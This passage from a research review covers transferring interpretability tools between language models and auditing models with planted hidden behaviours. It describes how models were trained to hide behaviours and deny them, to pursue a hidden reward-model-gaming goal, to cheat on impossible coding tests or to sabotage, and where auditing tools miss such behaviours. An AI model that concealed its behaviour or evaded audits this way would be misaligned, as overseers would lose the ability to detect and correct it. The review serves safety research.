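The singular value decomposition XᵀY = UΣVᵀ gives the solution R = UVᵀ. This leaves out Σ, which measures how strongly the two models vary together along each direction, so the map preserves a tool's length even along directions in which the fitting data hardly vary.

With up to 20,000 sentences from SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, the less restricted maps explained 58% to 66% of the variance in new sentences. The rotation explained 41%, even with the best overall rescaling. But probes transferred better with the rotation at every amount of data. With 600 sentences, the typical AUROC across four tasks was 0.88 for the rotation and 0.81 to 0.85 for the alternatives. With 20,000 sentences, the rotation's score rose only to 0.89.

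This result matches Armstrong and colleagues' account of coverage quite well. A map can predict its training data accurately but still cover a tool poorly, so its fit to general text is not a reliable way to judge it. The top quarter of directions contained 97.3% of the variance in the SQuAD sentences, but about 20% of the truthfulness probe and 40% of the maths probe, by squared length, lay outside that quarter. A ridge map can almost ignore the remaining directions and still predict SQuAD activations accurately. Alpman and Altun found that the ridge map shrank the weakest quarter about seven times as much as the strongest.

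Text with better coverage also gave better results, as expected. Replacing the SQuAD sentences with 600 unlabelled prompts from the probe's own domain raised the average across the four tasks from 0.88 to 0.90. On one out-of-distribution test, detecting prompt injections (instructions planted to hijack a model), a mixture of prose, code, dialogue and several languages raised the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.89. This mixture contained only 600 prompts but did better than 5,000 SQuAD sentences.

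Coverage may also explain an uneven result in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), where Chen and colleagues transferred steering vectors for languages from Gemma 2 9B to Gemma 2 2B. The smaller model's own vectors succeeded 31% of the time for Bulgarian and 42% for Czech, while the transferred vectors succeeded 1% and 2% of the time. Languages that were more common in a sample of web text tended to transfer better. A map fitted on ordinary web text would have few examples of the rarer languages, though the models may also represent those languages less consistently.

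It is unclear whether ridge regression or a rotation is the better choice once the map includes suitable prompts. Ridge regression transferred Armstrong and colleagues' tools with little loss under those conditions, and a rotation worked well for Alpman and Altun, but the two studies used different models and tasks.

### Labels that change with the model

Alpman and Altun's probes transferred well when they detected a property of the text. On three such tasks (harmful conversations, unsafe prompts and the difficulty of maths problems), they kept 94% to 99.5% of the native probes' above-chance AUROC. They transferred less well on sycophancy, where they had to predict whether the target model would change its answer to agree with the user. AUROC fell from 0.78 for a native mean-difference probe to 0.71 for a transferred one, and from 0.82 to 0.62 for logistic probes.

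Reused tools fail partly because the correct label depends on the model. Suppose that, on ten prompts, model A gives in to the user on prompts 1 to 5 and model B on prompts 4 to 8. A perfect probe for A's behaviour would be right about B on only four prompts: 4, 5, 9 and 10. Even a perfect map between the models wouldn't help, because the probe would still predict what A does.

Alpman and Altun measured how closely the models agreed about when to give in, using Cohen's κ (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement). On prompts where the user argued against the right answer, κ was only 0.26, and disagreement over labels accounted for about 98% of the mean-difference probe's loss. Across all 300 prompts it accounted for 31%, and the rest came from the direction itself. The test covered only 32 claims and four models, so the exact split is uncertain. A user can check for such disagreement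 before fitting any map by running both models on the same prompts and comparing their behavior.

### Which layers to match

Carrying a tool also requires a decision about which layer of the target corresponds to which layer of the source. Most researchers match layers by relative depth, pairing layer 16 of 32 with layer 21 of 42. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, tested a more flexible method called MATCHA on 42 ordered pairs of seven models. It predicts each layer of the target from a weighted mixture of source layers,

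x̃ₗ = Σⱼ αₗⱼ xⱼ, with Σⱼ αₗⱼ = 1,

and then uses one shared network to convert the result into the target's coordinates. The weights α depend on the prompt, so the same target layer can draw on slightly different source layers for different texts.

The learned weights mostly matched layers by depth, early layers with early layers, but they mixed several neighbouring source layers for each target layer. Restricting the mixture to a single layer worsened every retrieval score, including recall at 1, which measures how often the closest match to a mapped activation is the right one.

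| Method | Similar size | Larger to smaller | Smaller to larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, relative depth | 0.541 | 0.617 | 0.627 |
| MATCHA's training, relative depth | 0.727 | 0.757 | 0.686 |
| MATCHA, learned layers | 0.833 | 0.847 | 0.808 |

For models of similar size, learning the layers improved recall by about 11 points, a little over a third of MATCHA's advantage over linear regression. The rest came from other parts of the method. Learning the layers helped particularly when the models came from different families or had different numbers of layers.

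Alpman and Altun's results show that better retrieval doesn't guarantee better tools, but Sudakov and colleagues also found that a hallucination probe transferred better with MATCHA than with the other methods. Armstrong and colleagues, however, matched layers by relative depth and recovered 102% of the refusal effect both within and across families, provided the map included task prompts. A single well-covered direction may transfer even when layers are only roughly matched, while reconstructing the whole activation may require a closer match.

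The layer can also be wrong for the tool itself. In Armstrong and colleagues' test, Llama-3.1-8B's own refusal direction could make it refuse every harmless prompt when applied a quarter or half of the way up the model, but never more than 6% of them at three quarters of the way up. Qwen2.5-72B showed the reverse pattern. A direction carried into either model at the wrong depth would have seemed to fail because of a bad map, but the model's native direction would have failed there too. Trying the native tool at a few depths first avoids this confusion.

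### Fine-tuned copies

A tool built for one model usually runs on a fine-tuned copy of it without any map. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) tested steering vectors trained to improve performance in mathematics, swapping them among the base, chat and maths versions of Qwen2.5, and between the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B. In most cases, a vector from another version produced a worthwhile part of the gain that the model got from its own.

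Some tools transfer less consistently than others. When Armstrong and colleagues moved tools between base and chat models, the truthfulness and sentiment tools lost little, but recovery on ARC ranged from 61% to 92%, even when the maps included task prompts.

SAEs moved from a base model to its chat version need a separate test, because these results concern single directions, not a dictionary of thousands of features. The SAE will run, since the activations have the same size, but chat training may have changed what some features respond to, or added something for which the SAE has no feature. A user can measure the reconstruction error on the chat model's own conversations without labeled data, and a large rise is a clear warning. A small error is weaker evidence, because it doesn't show that each feature still matches its label, so the user should also check the labels of the features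 they rely on against new conversations.

Activation oracles can fail in a less obvious way. Karvonen and colleagues trained theirs on ordinary models and used them on copies with a planted secret. Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues tested what happens when the model used to train the oracle already has the behaviour the auditor is looking for. They used copies of OLMo-2-1B that had either a preference for Italian food or a fixation on military submarines. They trained one oracle on each kind of copy and one on an ordinary version. An AI investigator then tried to identify each copy's behaviour from the oracle's answers.

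The "Italian food" oracle was bad at detecting the preference for Italian food but could still detect the fixation on submarines, and the "submarine" oracle showed the reverse pattern. Each detected the other behaviour about as well as the oracle from the ordinary model did. The test covered seven copies with each behaviour, all trained by different methods, and the blind spot appeared across them. It remained when the oracle received the difference between the activations of the audited copy and those of its own base model.

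Fornasiere and colleagues also tested copies of Gemma 2 9B that hide a secret word in the game Taboo. Here too, an oracle trained on a copy did much worse at reading that copy than an oracle trained on the original Gemma. They suggest, as an intuition and not a proven mechanism, that an oracle learns to ignore anything that is always present in its training but never helps it answer. An oracle trained on an ordinary model would not have learned to ignore the behaviour, so it could still report that behaviour when reading a copy.

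It therefore matters when the model acquired the behaviour. If the behaviour came from a known round of fine-tuning, the auditor can train the oracle on the version of the model from before that round. If it emerged during the original training, there may be no earlier version without it, and an oracle reused on dozens of copies would have the same blind spot in every audit. The experiment is a worst case, because the models used to train the oracles showed the behaviour at full strength. Fornasiere and colleagues recommend that researchers also report how well an oracle performs on the same model it was trained on.

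### The same model in a new setting

Steering can be unreliable even when the model and the vector stay the same. Tan and colleagues (2024) found that its effect varied greatly between inputs and between behaviours. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that success still varies by method, behaviour and task, and calls it a long-term goal to predict steerability from a description of the behaviour.

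*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) proposes that a steering vector's effect depends on geometry specific to each input. A vector that brings out the intended concept for one prompt might activate a competing concept for another. If that is right, an average result across prompts can hide many failures. *Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering* (2025) gives a simpler practical rule, that a vector works best on data similar to its training data.

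A steering vector can transfer well and still have a weak effect in a new setting. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) takes vectors trained with one cue or dataset and tests them with another. The effect correlated strongly with how well a vector trained in the test setting worked there (r = 0.87 across cues and 0.97 across datasets), but only weakly with how well the borrowed vector worked in its original setting (r = 0.11 and 0.22). So if steering fails with a new kind of prompt, a vector built for that prompt may fail too.

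#### From chat to agents

Researchers usually tune steering in short chats, but many models now work as agents, which use tools and act over several turns. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, compared six models in both settings. The usual measure is a ratio,

T = (effect as an agent) / (effect in chat),

where T above 1 means that steering is stronger in the agent. The ratio can change with the strength of steering, as a toy example shows. Suppose that the effect at strength α is 1/(1 + (m/α)ʰ), where m is the strength that gives half the maximum effect and h is the steepness of the curve. Let m = 4 and h = 4 in chat, and m = 2 and h = 1 in the agent.

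| Strength | Effect in chat | Effect in the agent | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 8.5 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

The agent appears to greatly amplify steering at strength 2 but weaken it at strength 8, so a researcher who tested only one of these strengths would not see that the effect depends on strength.

Pinto found this reversal in all five cases where the comparison was possible. For one vector in Qwen2.5-7B, T ranged from 10.05 to 0.84 depending on the strength, and for one in Llama-3.1-8B it ranged from 0.07 to 1.11. Pinto therefore recommends testing a range of strengths in both chat and agent settings and comparing the midpoints, m. For vectors that cause refusal, Llama needed about 21% more strength as an agent than in chat, while Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B needed about 38% less. Qwen2.5-3B showed no clear change. Pinto's attempt to predict these shifts failed on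 new cases, so for now users have to measure them.

Strong steering can produce a false result if the model stops writing coherently. In one OLMo-2-7B agent, the measured effect rose to 0.995 at strength 30 and fell to about zero at 43, where the output was no longer coherent. A curve fitted through these points put the agent's midpoint 20 units above the chat midpoint, but the effect first reached half at a strength 3.6 units below the chat midpoint. Pinto excluded the case.

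#### Probes on new text

A failure that seems to come from carrying a tool can be caused by the new setting. Alpman and Altun trained probes on short prompts and used them to look for injected instructions in documents of about 4,000 tokens. The carried probes had an AUROC of only 0.72 to 0.76, but native probes trained on the same short prompts scored 0.77, so the change of text caused nearly all of the failure. A simple word-frequency classifier trained on long documents reached 0.84.

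A probe can still distinguish safe from unsafe prompts on a new dataset but need a new threshold for raising an alarm. Alpman and Altun set the threshold so that 5% of harmless prompts in one dataset would trigger an alarm, then used it on safe prompts from XSTest, many of which superficially resemble unsafe ones. False alarms rose to 31% for the carried probe and 27% for the native one. When they set the threshold on safe XSTest prompts instead, false alarms on other safe XSTest prompts stayed near 5%, and the carried probe caught 81% of the unsafe prompts, compared with 86% for the native probe.

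#### A direction that held up

Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, found a steering direction that controls whether a model relies on what it learned in training or on what the prompt contains, and that works across a wide range of tasks. To find it, they compared the model's activations on a plain question, such as "What is the capital of France?", with its activations on the same question after a false statement that the capital is Lyon. They chose the layer where the average activations for the two kinds of prompt pointed in the most different directions, and used the difference between those averages as the steering direction.

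On the NQ-Swap dataset, steering towards learned knowledge raised the share of answers based only on that knowledge from 34% to 57% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 33% to 81% in Gemma 2 9B. The gain in Qwen3-8B was smaller, from 47% to 55%. As a control, Lou and colleagues steered with directions made from random splits of the data, and the rates barely changed. This is strong evidence that the effect depends on the contrast between the prompts, and not just on the strength of the steering.

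The same direction also worked with other formats, types of fact and datasets. Steering the opposite way helped models use retrieved documents, records of earlier conversations and written rules, even though the direction came from simple factual conflicts. Each of the four models had its own direction, so this is evidence of reuse across tasks within a model, not across models.

Even here, the benefit depended on the amount of contextual evidence. With the least evidence, steering towards the prompt raised Llama's use of it from 49.4% to 55.5%. With the most, the model already relied on the prompt 73.5% of the time, and steering added only 1.3 points. Steering towards learned knowledge in that setting still raised its use from 17% to 48%, so the small gain doesn't mean that the direction had stopped working.

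### A checklist for reuse

1. **A working native reference.** Build the tool in the target, at the layer and in the setting where you plan to use it, and check that it has a clear effect. Armstrong and colleagues required at least 30 percentage points for refusal and 5 for correctness before they calculated recovery. If there are no labels for a native tool, collect a small labelled test set and report the carried tool's actual performance on it.
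2. **Random controls.** Compare the carried tool with several random directions of the same length, and with random source directions sent through the same map. One random direction isn't enough, since the verdict on Syed's native Gemma direction changed with the seed.
3. **Equal side effects.** Test several strengths, and compare tools at strengths that disturb the model equally on unrelated text. Read some of the outputs to make sure that they are still coherent.
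4. **Held-out settings.** Test on prompts that played no part in building the tool, fitting the map or choosing the strength. Include the length, format and tools of the intended use, and set any alarm threshold on separate examples from that setting.

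## Testing tools on models with planted behaviours

Researchers can test a transferred refusal direction by counting refusals, but it is much harder to test a tool meant to reveal something nobody knows about yet. If an auditor uses an activation oracle on an ordinary model and reports a secret political loyalty, there is no known answer to check the report against. If the auditor reports nothing, the tool may have missed something, or there may have been nothing to find.

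Researchers plant a behaviour in a model, and usually train the model to deny it, so that they can check the findings of an investigator who hasn't been told what the behaviour is. They call the model a *model organism*, a term from biology, and the exercise an *auditing game*.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) explains that researchers judge a tool in these games by its uplift:

uplift = (success rate with the tool) − (success rate without it).

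The subtraction matters because some planted behaviours are obvious in conversation. If an investigator detects a model's constant flattery 90% of the time both with and without a tool, the tool's uplift is zero.

### The auditing agents of 2025

The first investigators were people. In one early game, three of four human teams discovered a hidden goal that researchers at Anthropic had trained into a model. The goal was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that rate answers during training, even where their ratings were flawed. But each person can play a given game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. People also vary in skill, and experts are scarce.

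In July 2025 Anthropic presented AI agents that can play the same game any number of times from the same starting point. The investigator agent could chat with the model, search its training data by meaning and use interpretability tools. In one run, the interpretability tools led it to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, which it then confirmed by testing the model.

A single agent found the hidden goal 13% of the time under realistic conditions. It often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. For comparison, the chance that at least one of four independent agents would succeed is 1 − 0.87⁴, or 43%, though someone would still have to recognise which agent was right.

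Anthropic reports that the interpretability tools and the search of the training data were key to winning the game. This is encouraging for white-box tools, but the result covers one hidden goal in one model, and Anthropic tested the agents on the same game it had used to develop them. An outside auditor may also have no access to the training data. The agents sometimes lost track of a long investigation in ways that a person wouldn't, so a tool may not help agents and people equally.

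### How AuditBench plants a behaviour

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare tools on many models. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treats everyone else normally. All the models are copies of Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4.

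They planted each behaviour in two ways.

- *Transcripts.* They trained the model on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones.
- *Synthetic documents.* They trained the model on 40,000 invented documents about researchers discovering the behaviour in PRISM-4. The model learns to act as the documents describe, without any example conversations.

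Many of these models admitted to their planted behaviour. Before any further training, the models trained on documents confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on transcripts to about 9%. To train the models not to confess, Sheshadri and colleagues used an automated attacker to extract confessions and had another language model remove them from the replies. They trained one version of each model on the rewritten replies with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and another with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which also uses the original confessions as examples to avoid. KTO reduced the confession rate to about 1% or 2%.

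Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of teaching concealment gives 56 models. The investigator is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It can always chat with the target, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it has one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it makes ten guesses, and a judge counts the run as a success if any guess is right. Sixteen runs for each model and configuration make 11,648 investigations.

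### Which tools helped

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user messages or prefilling, used directly | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User messages with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Conversations recorded by Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

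In text completion, the target continues raw text with no chat format. The helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, runs the target on all of them and returns the results. The agent can give the helper a hint about what to look for. The helper made a large difference, since the same three techniques gave no uplift when the agent had to write each prompt itself.

These figures come from a revised version of the study. Sheshadri and colleagues found that, on average, about 11% of the KTO training pairs had a user's message where the assistant's reply should have been, and that the affected models sometimes went on to write the user's next message. The researchers corrected the data, retrained those models and repeated all the experiments. The results hardly changed. In their announcement of the first version, the agent with no extra tool succeeded about 37% of the time, and the best tools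 also passed 50%.

Activation oracles were among the best white-box tools, along with a steering vector designed to imitate a prefilled confession. Each beat ordinary chat on eight of the 14 behaviours. The oracle's most striking success was with a model that is sceptical of AI regulation when it discusses specific laws. When this model was trained on documents and then with SFT, the agent identified the behaviour in one of 16 runs without a tool and in 14 (88%) with the oracle. In the first version, the comparison was 88% against 0%. SAEs helped the agent identify the behaviour in eight of 16 runs by showing features related to AI governance.

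Prefilling and text completion with a helper each succeeded in 15 of 16 runs, so the oracle wasn't the only tool that did well. The model was one of 12 that Sheshadri and colleagues had used to develop the tools, so the result may overstate how well all of them work. None of the white-box tools helped on the model that is nice only to Anthropic researchers. There the agent did best by having the target write user messages. The target invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to test how the target treated staff of different AI companies. This worked in 15 of 16 runs on the model trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the one trained on transcripts.

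AuditBench may underestimate what an oracle can do, because the agent couldn't ask it questions. The agent received only a fixed set of descriptions, which Sheshadri and colleagues had made by asking the oracle one default question about the activations from 50 general prompts. By contrast, the agent could use hints to guide the black-box tools that had a helper.

### Why good evidence may not help an agent

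Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an agent. They gave a tool's output to a language model in a single prompt and asked for ten guesses, or had a judge who knew the right answer look for strong evidence in the output. Some tools did well on these tests but hardly helped the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

Agents often don't use the tool, or use it badly. In two thirds of the runs where text completion was available without a helper, the agent never tried it. Text completion with a helper reliably revealed some behaviours in models trained on documents. Without the helper, the agent succeeded on those behaviours only about 15% of the time. With prefilling, the agent often supplied opening words that the model would probably have written anyway.

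A noisy tool can also lead the agent away from methods that were working. Models steered towards honesty often falsely confessed to misbehaviour, which the agent then spent its time investigating. Agents that read Petri's summaries asked the target about a third as many questions. In half of these runs, they used the questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which agents without Petri almost never raised. Compared with chat, Petri made the agent better at finding some behaviours and worse at finding others. The agent identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs with Petri and 17 without it, but its score for a concern about animal welfare fell from 60 to 37 with Petri.

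Finally, recognising evidence for a known answer is easier than guessing the answer from the evidence. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. The SAE showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is a good clue if you already know about the cheating, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and code. The agent can also misread black-box evidence. Petri's summaries described a model that grows more enthusiastic during a conversation, and the agent took this for sycophancy.

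These losses multiply. Suppose an agent uses a tool in 40% of runs, the tool gives a good clue in 90% of those, and the agent turns half of the clues into a correct guess. The tool then leads to a correct guess in 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 18% of runs, although it would score 90% if tested by itself. If using the tool also makes the agent neglect ordinary conversation, its uplift could be negative.

AuditBench therefore measures how well a tool, its packaging and a particular agent work together. A more capable agent might ask better questions and ignore more of the noise, so the gap could narrow without any improvement in the tools. The experiments with a helper also show that packaging can matter more than the technique inside it, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean the technique is useless.

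### The same behaviour, planted differently

A tool's success also depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the target model. The table gives the average effect of the five white-box tools compared with ordinary chat.

| How the behaviour was planted and concealed | Change in success rate with a white-box tool |
|---|---|
| Documents, then SFT | +6.7 points |
| Transcripts, then SFT | Less than 1 point |
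| Documents, then KTO | −3.5 points |
| Transcripts, then KTO | −3.8 points |

Interpretability tools appear to help an auditor on the models in the first row but to get in the way on those in the last. The black-box tools' results depended just as much on which models were tested. Text completion with a helper succeeded 86.6% and 82.6% of the time on the two groups of models trained on documents, probably because continuing raw text resembles their training. Its overall score of 58.0% implies an average of only about 31% on the models trained on transcripts. On transcript models with KTO, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the 12 did worse.

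One weakness of these comparisons is that AuditBench didn't make the behaviour equally strong in the different versions of a model, and a behaviour that appears more often is easier to detect. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this. They planted three harmless behaviours in two small models, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. The behaviours were a belief in eight false facts about baking cakes (such as an oven temperature of 450°F), a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in military discussions.

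Szablewski and colleagues used seven training methods for each behaviour. Six are ordinary fine-tuning on transcripts, on synthetic documents, or by direct preference optimisation (DPO), each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. The seventh method, integrated DPO, is meant to be more realistic. OLMo's developers published the roughly 378,000 pairs they had used in the DPO stage of the original training, so the researchers could repeat that stage with the behaviour included in less than 2.5% of the data, and nothing marks it as a later addition.

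They then adjusted the amount and speed of training until the versions of a behaviour appeared about equally often. For example, the OLMo models they compared mentioned submarines in 75% to 81% of their answers to military prompts, up from 21% for the original model. Including repeats and variations, they trained 61 models this way.

They made another 96 by distillation, in which one model (the student) learns from answers written by another (the teacher). Each OLMo student learned from a Gemma teacher and each Gemma student from an OLMo teacher. Some teachers had a behaviour planted by training, and others were following a prompt.

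### How far the results moved

Activation oracles identified the planted behaviour 41.1% of the time in the trained models but 16.3% in students of trained teachers, although the students showed the behaviour about as often. Accuracy was 5 to 55 percentage points lower on the students, across every behaviour and both architectures. It also varied with how the teacher was trained, at 28.9% on students of teachers trained on transcripts, 21.7% for documents and 5.6% for DPO. Accuracy was 10.8% on models trained by integrated DPO.

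Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual methods of planting a behaviour leave traces because the training data has an unnatural style. A student model learns from answers in its teacher's ordinary style, so it doesn't pick up those traces. If this is right, part of an oracle's success on a standard test model comes from detecting the recent fine-tuning, which wouldn't help with a behaviour that arose in some other way.

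The logit lens varied even more. Szablewski and colleagues subtracted the activations of an earlier version of the model from those of the trained model, applied the lens to the difference, and added up the probabilities of words related to the behaviour. These are the results for submarines in OLMo, which has 16 layers.

| Training method | Layer before last | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 1.2% | 3.4% |
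| DPO with unrelated data | 7.3% | 9.5% |
| DPO alone | 10.1% | 20.8% |
| Transcripts with unrelated data | 0.8% | 16.2% |
| Transcripts alone | 0.3% | 68.7% |

At the last layer, the model trained only on transcripts was by far the easiest to read, with 20 times the score of the integrated one, but one layer earlier it was the hardest. Scores also varied greatly by behaviour. For cakes and Italian food, no training method scored above 2.4% at any tested layer, and many scores were too low to distinguish from noise. The models also showed the submarine behaviour most often, so the difference may be due to frequency as much as to the subject.

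Steering along the difference between the two models' activations gave broadly similar results. The integrated model was among the two hardest to read for every behaviour, but the order of the other methods varied by behaviour. The best layer also varied, from the middle of the network for Italian food to the end for submarines. Szablewski and colleagues tried SAEs only on Gemma, where the SAEs revealed almost nothing on unrelated prompts. Only one of 12 models scored above the noise level, with 0.062 against 0.057 for noise.

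The effect of architecture depended on the behaviour. For Italian food, oracles and steering ranked the training methods in much the same order on OLMo and Gemma, but for cakes the orders differed substantially. So a tool that passes a test on one base model needs to be tested again on another, even when the behaviour and training method are the same.

When Szablewski and colleagues retrained the cake models with the data in a different order, the scores barely changed, so chance in training is not the main cause of these differences. But when they taught the submarine habit with newly generated data, the models became consistently harder to read. Mixing in unrelated data, which earlier researchers had recommended for hiding such traces, had unpredictable effects. In eight comparisons with oracles, the behaviour became clearly harder to find in two, became easier to find in two and stayed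 about the same in four.

Nearly all the good scores also required comparing the model with an earlier version. The lens's figure for submarines fell from 68.7% to about 0.001% when it used only the trained model's activations. Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers have earlier versions of their own models, but an outside auditor may not. An earlier version is also little help if it already has the behaviour.

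### Models damaged by their training

Planting a behaviour can also harm the rest of the model, which distorts the test. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) compared two cake models that each showed the planted behaviour 71% of the time. One answered ordinary questions normally, while the other repeated itself. The logit lens found words related to the behaviour more often in the model that answered normally.

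The pattern held across 19 of the OLMo models from *The Model Organism Lottery*. The better a model did on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the better the logit lens revealed its planted behaviour, with a correlation of 0.76. How well the lens revealed the behaviour also correlated with the quality of the model's conversation, at 0.61. These correlations don't prove that damage hides the behaviour, because the training method could affect both. The 19 models also have only three planted behaviours between them.

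Wang and colleagues have stronger evidence from retraining. Other researchers had trained 80 models to each follow a secret rule for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Wang and colleagues used DPO to teach the same rules to fresh copies of the base model. The new versions were better at conversation, and their reasoning on maths problems looked more like the base model's. Where general ability recovered most, the logit lens also became more useful to an agent trying to work out the rule.

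A standard test model can be too easy because the style of its training data may leave traces that an ordinary model wouldn't have. It can also be too hard because damage to the model may make its activations less informative. These effects don't necessarily cancel out, and measuring how often the planted behaviour appears doesn't detect either one.

To limit the damage, Wang and colleagues recommend DPO over supervised fine-tuning, and averaging the trained weights with the original ones:

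W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁,

where W₀ is the original model, W₁ is the trained one, and q is between 0 and 1. If training moved a weight from 2.0 to 3.0, then q = 0.7 gives 2.7. A lower q restores more of the original model but weakens the planted behaviour, so the researcher has to find a value that keeps enough of both.

It is unclear how serious the problem is in AuditBench. Sheshadri and colleagues tested three of the retrained models, which kept 95.4% of the original model's ability to follow instructions but sometimes invented facts or went off topic. *Your model organisms might be fried* examined released test models for side effects. A reader replied that the models were still good assistants, and that the main problem was that the planted quirks were "more salient than would be ideal" for a stress test.

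### What a fairer test would vary

A ranking of tools depends on how researchers trained the test models. AuditBench's headline figures are averages over equal numbers of models trained on documents and on transcripts. If three quarters of the models had been trained on documents, the same agent using text completion with a helper would have scored about 71% instead of 58%, and if only a quarter had, about 45%.

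A fairer test would therefore plant each behaviour by several methods and report the results for each method separately. Szablewski and colleagues recommend including integrated models where possible, and students of DPO-trained teachers. The students take much less compute to make. An integrated run took about four hours on four H100 chips, while ordinary fine-tuning took around 30 minutes on a single older A100. Even integrated DPO changes only the last part of training. In a post about an earlier version of the study, also called *The model organism lottery*, the researchers expect fully realistic training to give significantly different results again.

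The base model should also vary in size and architecture. AuditBench's main results come from one 70-billion-parameter model, and *The Model Organism Lottery* used models with about a billion parameters, which may be too small for sophisticated behaviours like deception. For every test model, researchers should report how often the planted behaviour appears and how the training affected the model's other abilities. They should also run each tool with and without access to an earlier version of the model, since an auditor may not have one.

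The test should include some models with nothing planted in them. In AuditBench every model has a secret and the agent gets ten guesses, so nine wrong guesses don't lower its score if the tenth is right. A real auditor has to follow up every false lead. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included such controls. A person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and didn't flag either of two harmless ones. Five models are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, and the saboteurs weren't trained to hide what they did, so the task was easier than AuditBench's.

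Researchers should also test each tool with both a weak and a strong investigator agent, which would show how much of a low score is due to the tool. They should put similar effort into packaging each tool for the agent. For an activation oracle, that means at least letting the agent write its own questions.

All of these tests would still use planted behaviours. *Would this change your answer?* warns that uplift on such behaviours may not carry over to ones that arise naturally. It instead tests explanations of ordinary models by changing a prompt and checking whether the answer changes as predicted.

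## Does the tool add anything to reading the transcript?

Anyone who wants to know why a model did something can start by reading the transcript (the prompt and the model's replies). A white-box tool is worth the extra compute only if it leads to better answers than reading alone. The measure is again uplift, this time over a reader who has only the transcript.

Without a baseline that uses only the transcript, we can credit a tool for answers that a reader could have found in the text. The risk is higher with activation oracles because of text inversion, where the oracle recovers the text from the activations and answers from that.

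Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, call this the elicitation confounder, and derive a limit on what a tool can add. Let D be the transcript, V any explanation the model gives, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's answer to it. If Acc is the best accuracy anyone could achieve from the information in brackets, with X known in both cases, then

0 ≤ Acc(D, V, W) − Acc(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X)).

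I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much someone who already knows D, V and X can learn about Y from W. If the tool only repeats the transcript, I is zero and so is the gain. If I is 0.02 (in natural-log units), the gain is at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points. The gain cannot fall below zero for an ideal reader, who would ignore useless output, but real readers can be misled, so their uplift can be negative.

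### How CHIVE finds out what caused a behaviour

*Would this change your answer?*, published in August 2026, measures this uplift on behaviours that nobody planted. All four researchers (Karvonen, Ong, Kantamneni and Marks) had worked on activation oracles, and three had also worked on the NLA, so they had little reason to want the tools to fail. Their pipeline, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), has four steps.

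1. *Sample.* Run the target model on 4,714 prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collect 30 responses to each.
2. *Flag.* Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question for recognising the behaviour, which stays the same from then on.
3. *Edit.* An agent changes the prompt, collects 30 new responses and measures how often the behaviour now occurs. It runs 5 to 15 of these experiments, some of them meant to rule out rival explanations.
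4. *Verify.* A judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and the pipeline keeps only those with at least 8 out of 10.

The behaviours vary a lot. One model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the phrase was changed to "I love being accepted", the story stayed a comedy.

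A language model wrote the agent's explanations, and many are probably incomplete, so the researchers use only the measured results of the edits. Each investigation yields up to two true claims and two false ones. Each claim is that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points, and as false if it changed the rate by at most 15. The false claims are plausible because they come from edits the agent chose to try.

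The gap between 15 and 50 excludes cases that chance could decide. With 30 responses, a rate of 50% has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30), or about 9 points, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 13 points. A 50-point change is nearly four standard errors, so it is rarely due to chance, while a 25-point change might be.

The researchers then removed claims with a vague mechanism, claims whose result did not reproduce, and edits that changed more than one thing. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B and 1,497 about Qwen3-8B.

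### Five tool calls and no uplift

The predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, reads the transcript and one claim, then estimates the probability that the claim is true. Some predictors can also call one tool up to five times before answering.

- With the activation oracle, each call asks a question about a chosen stretch of the transcript.
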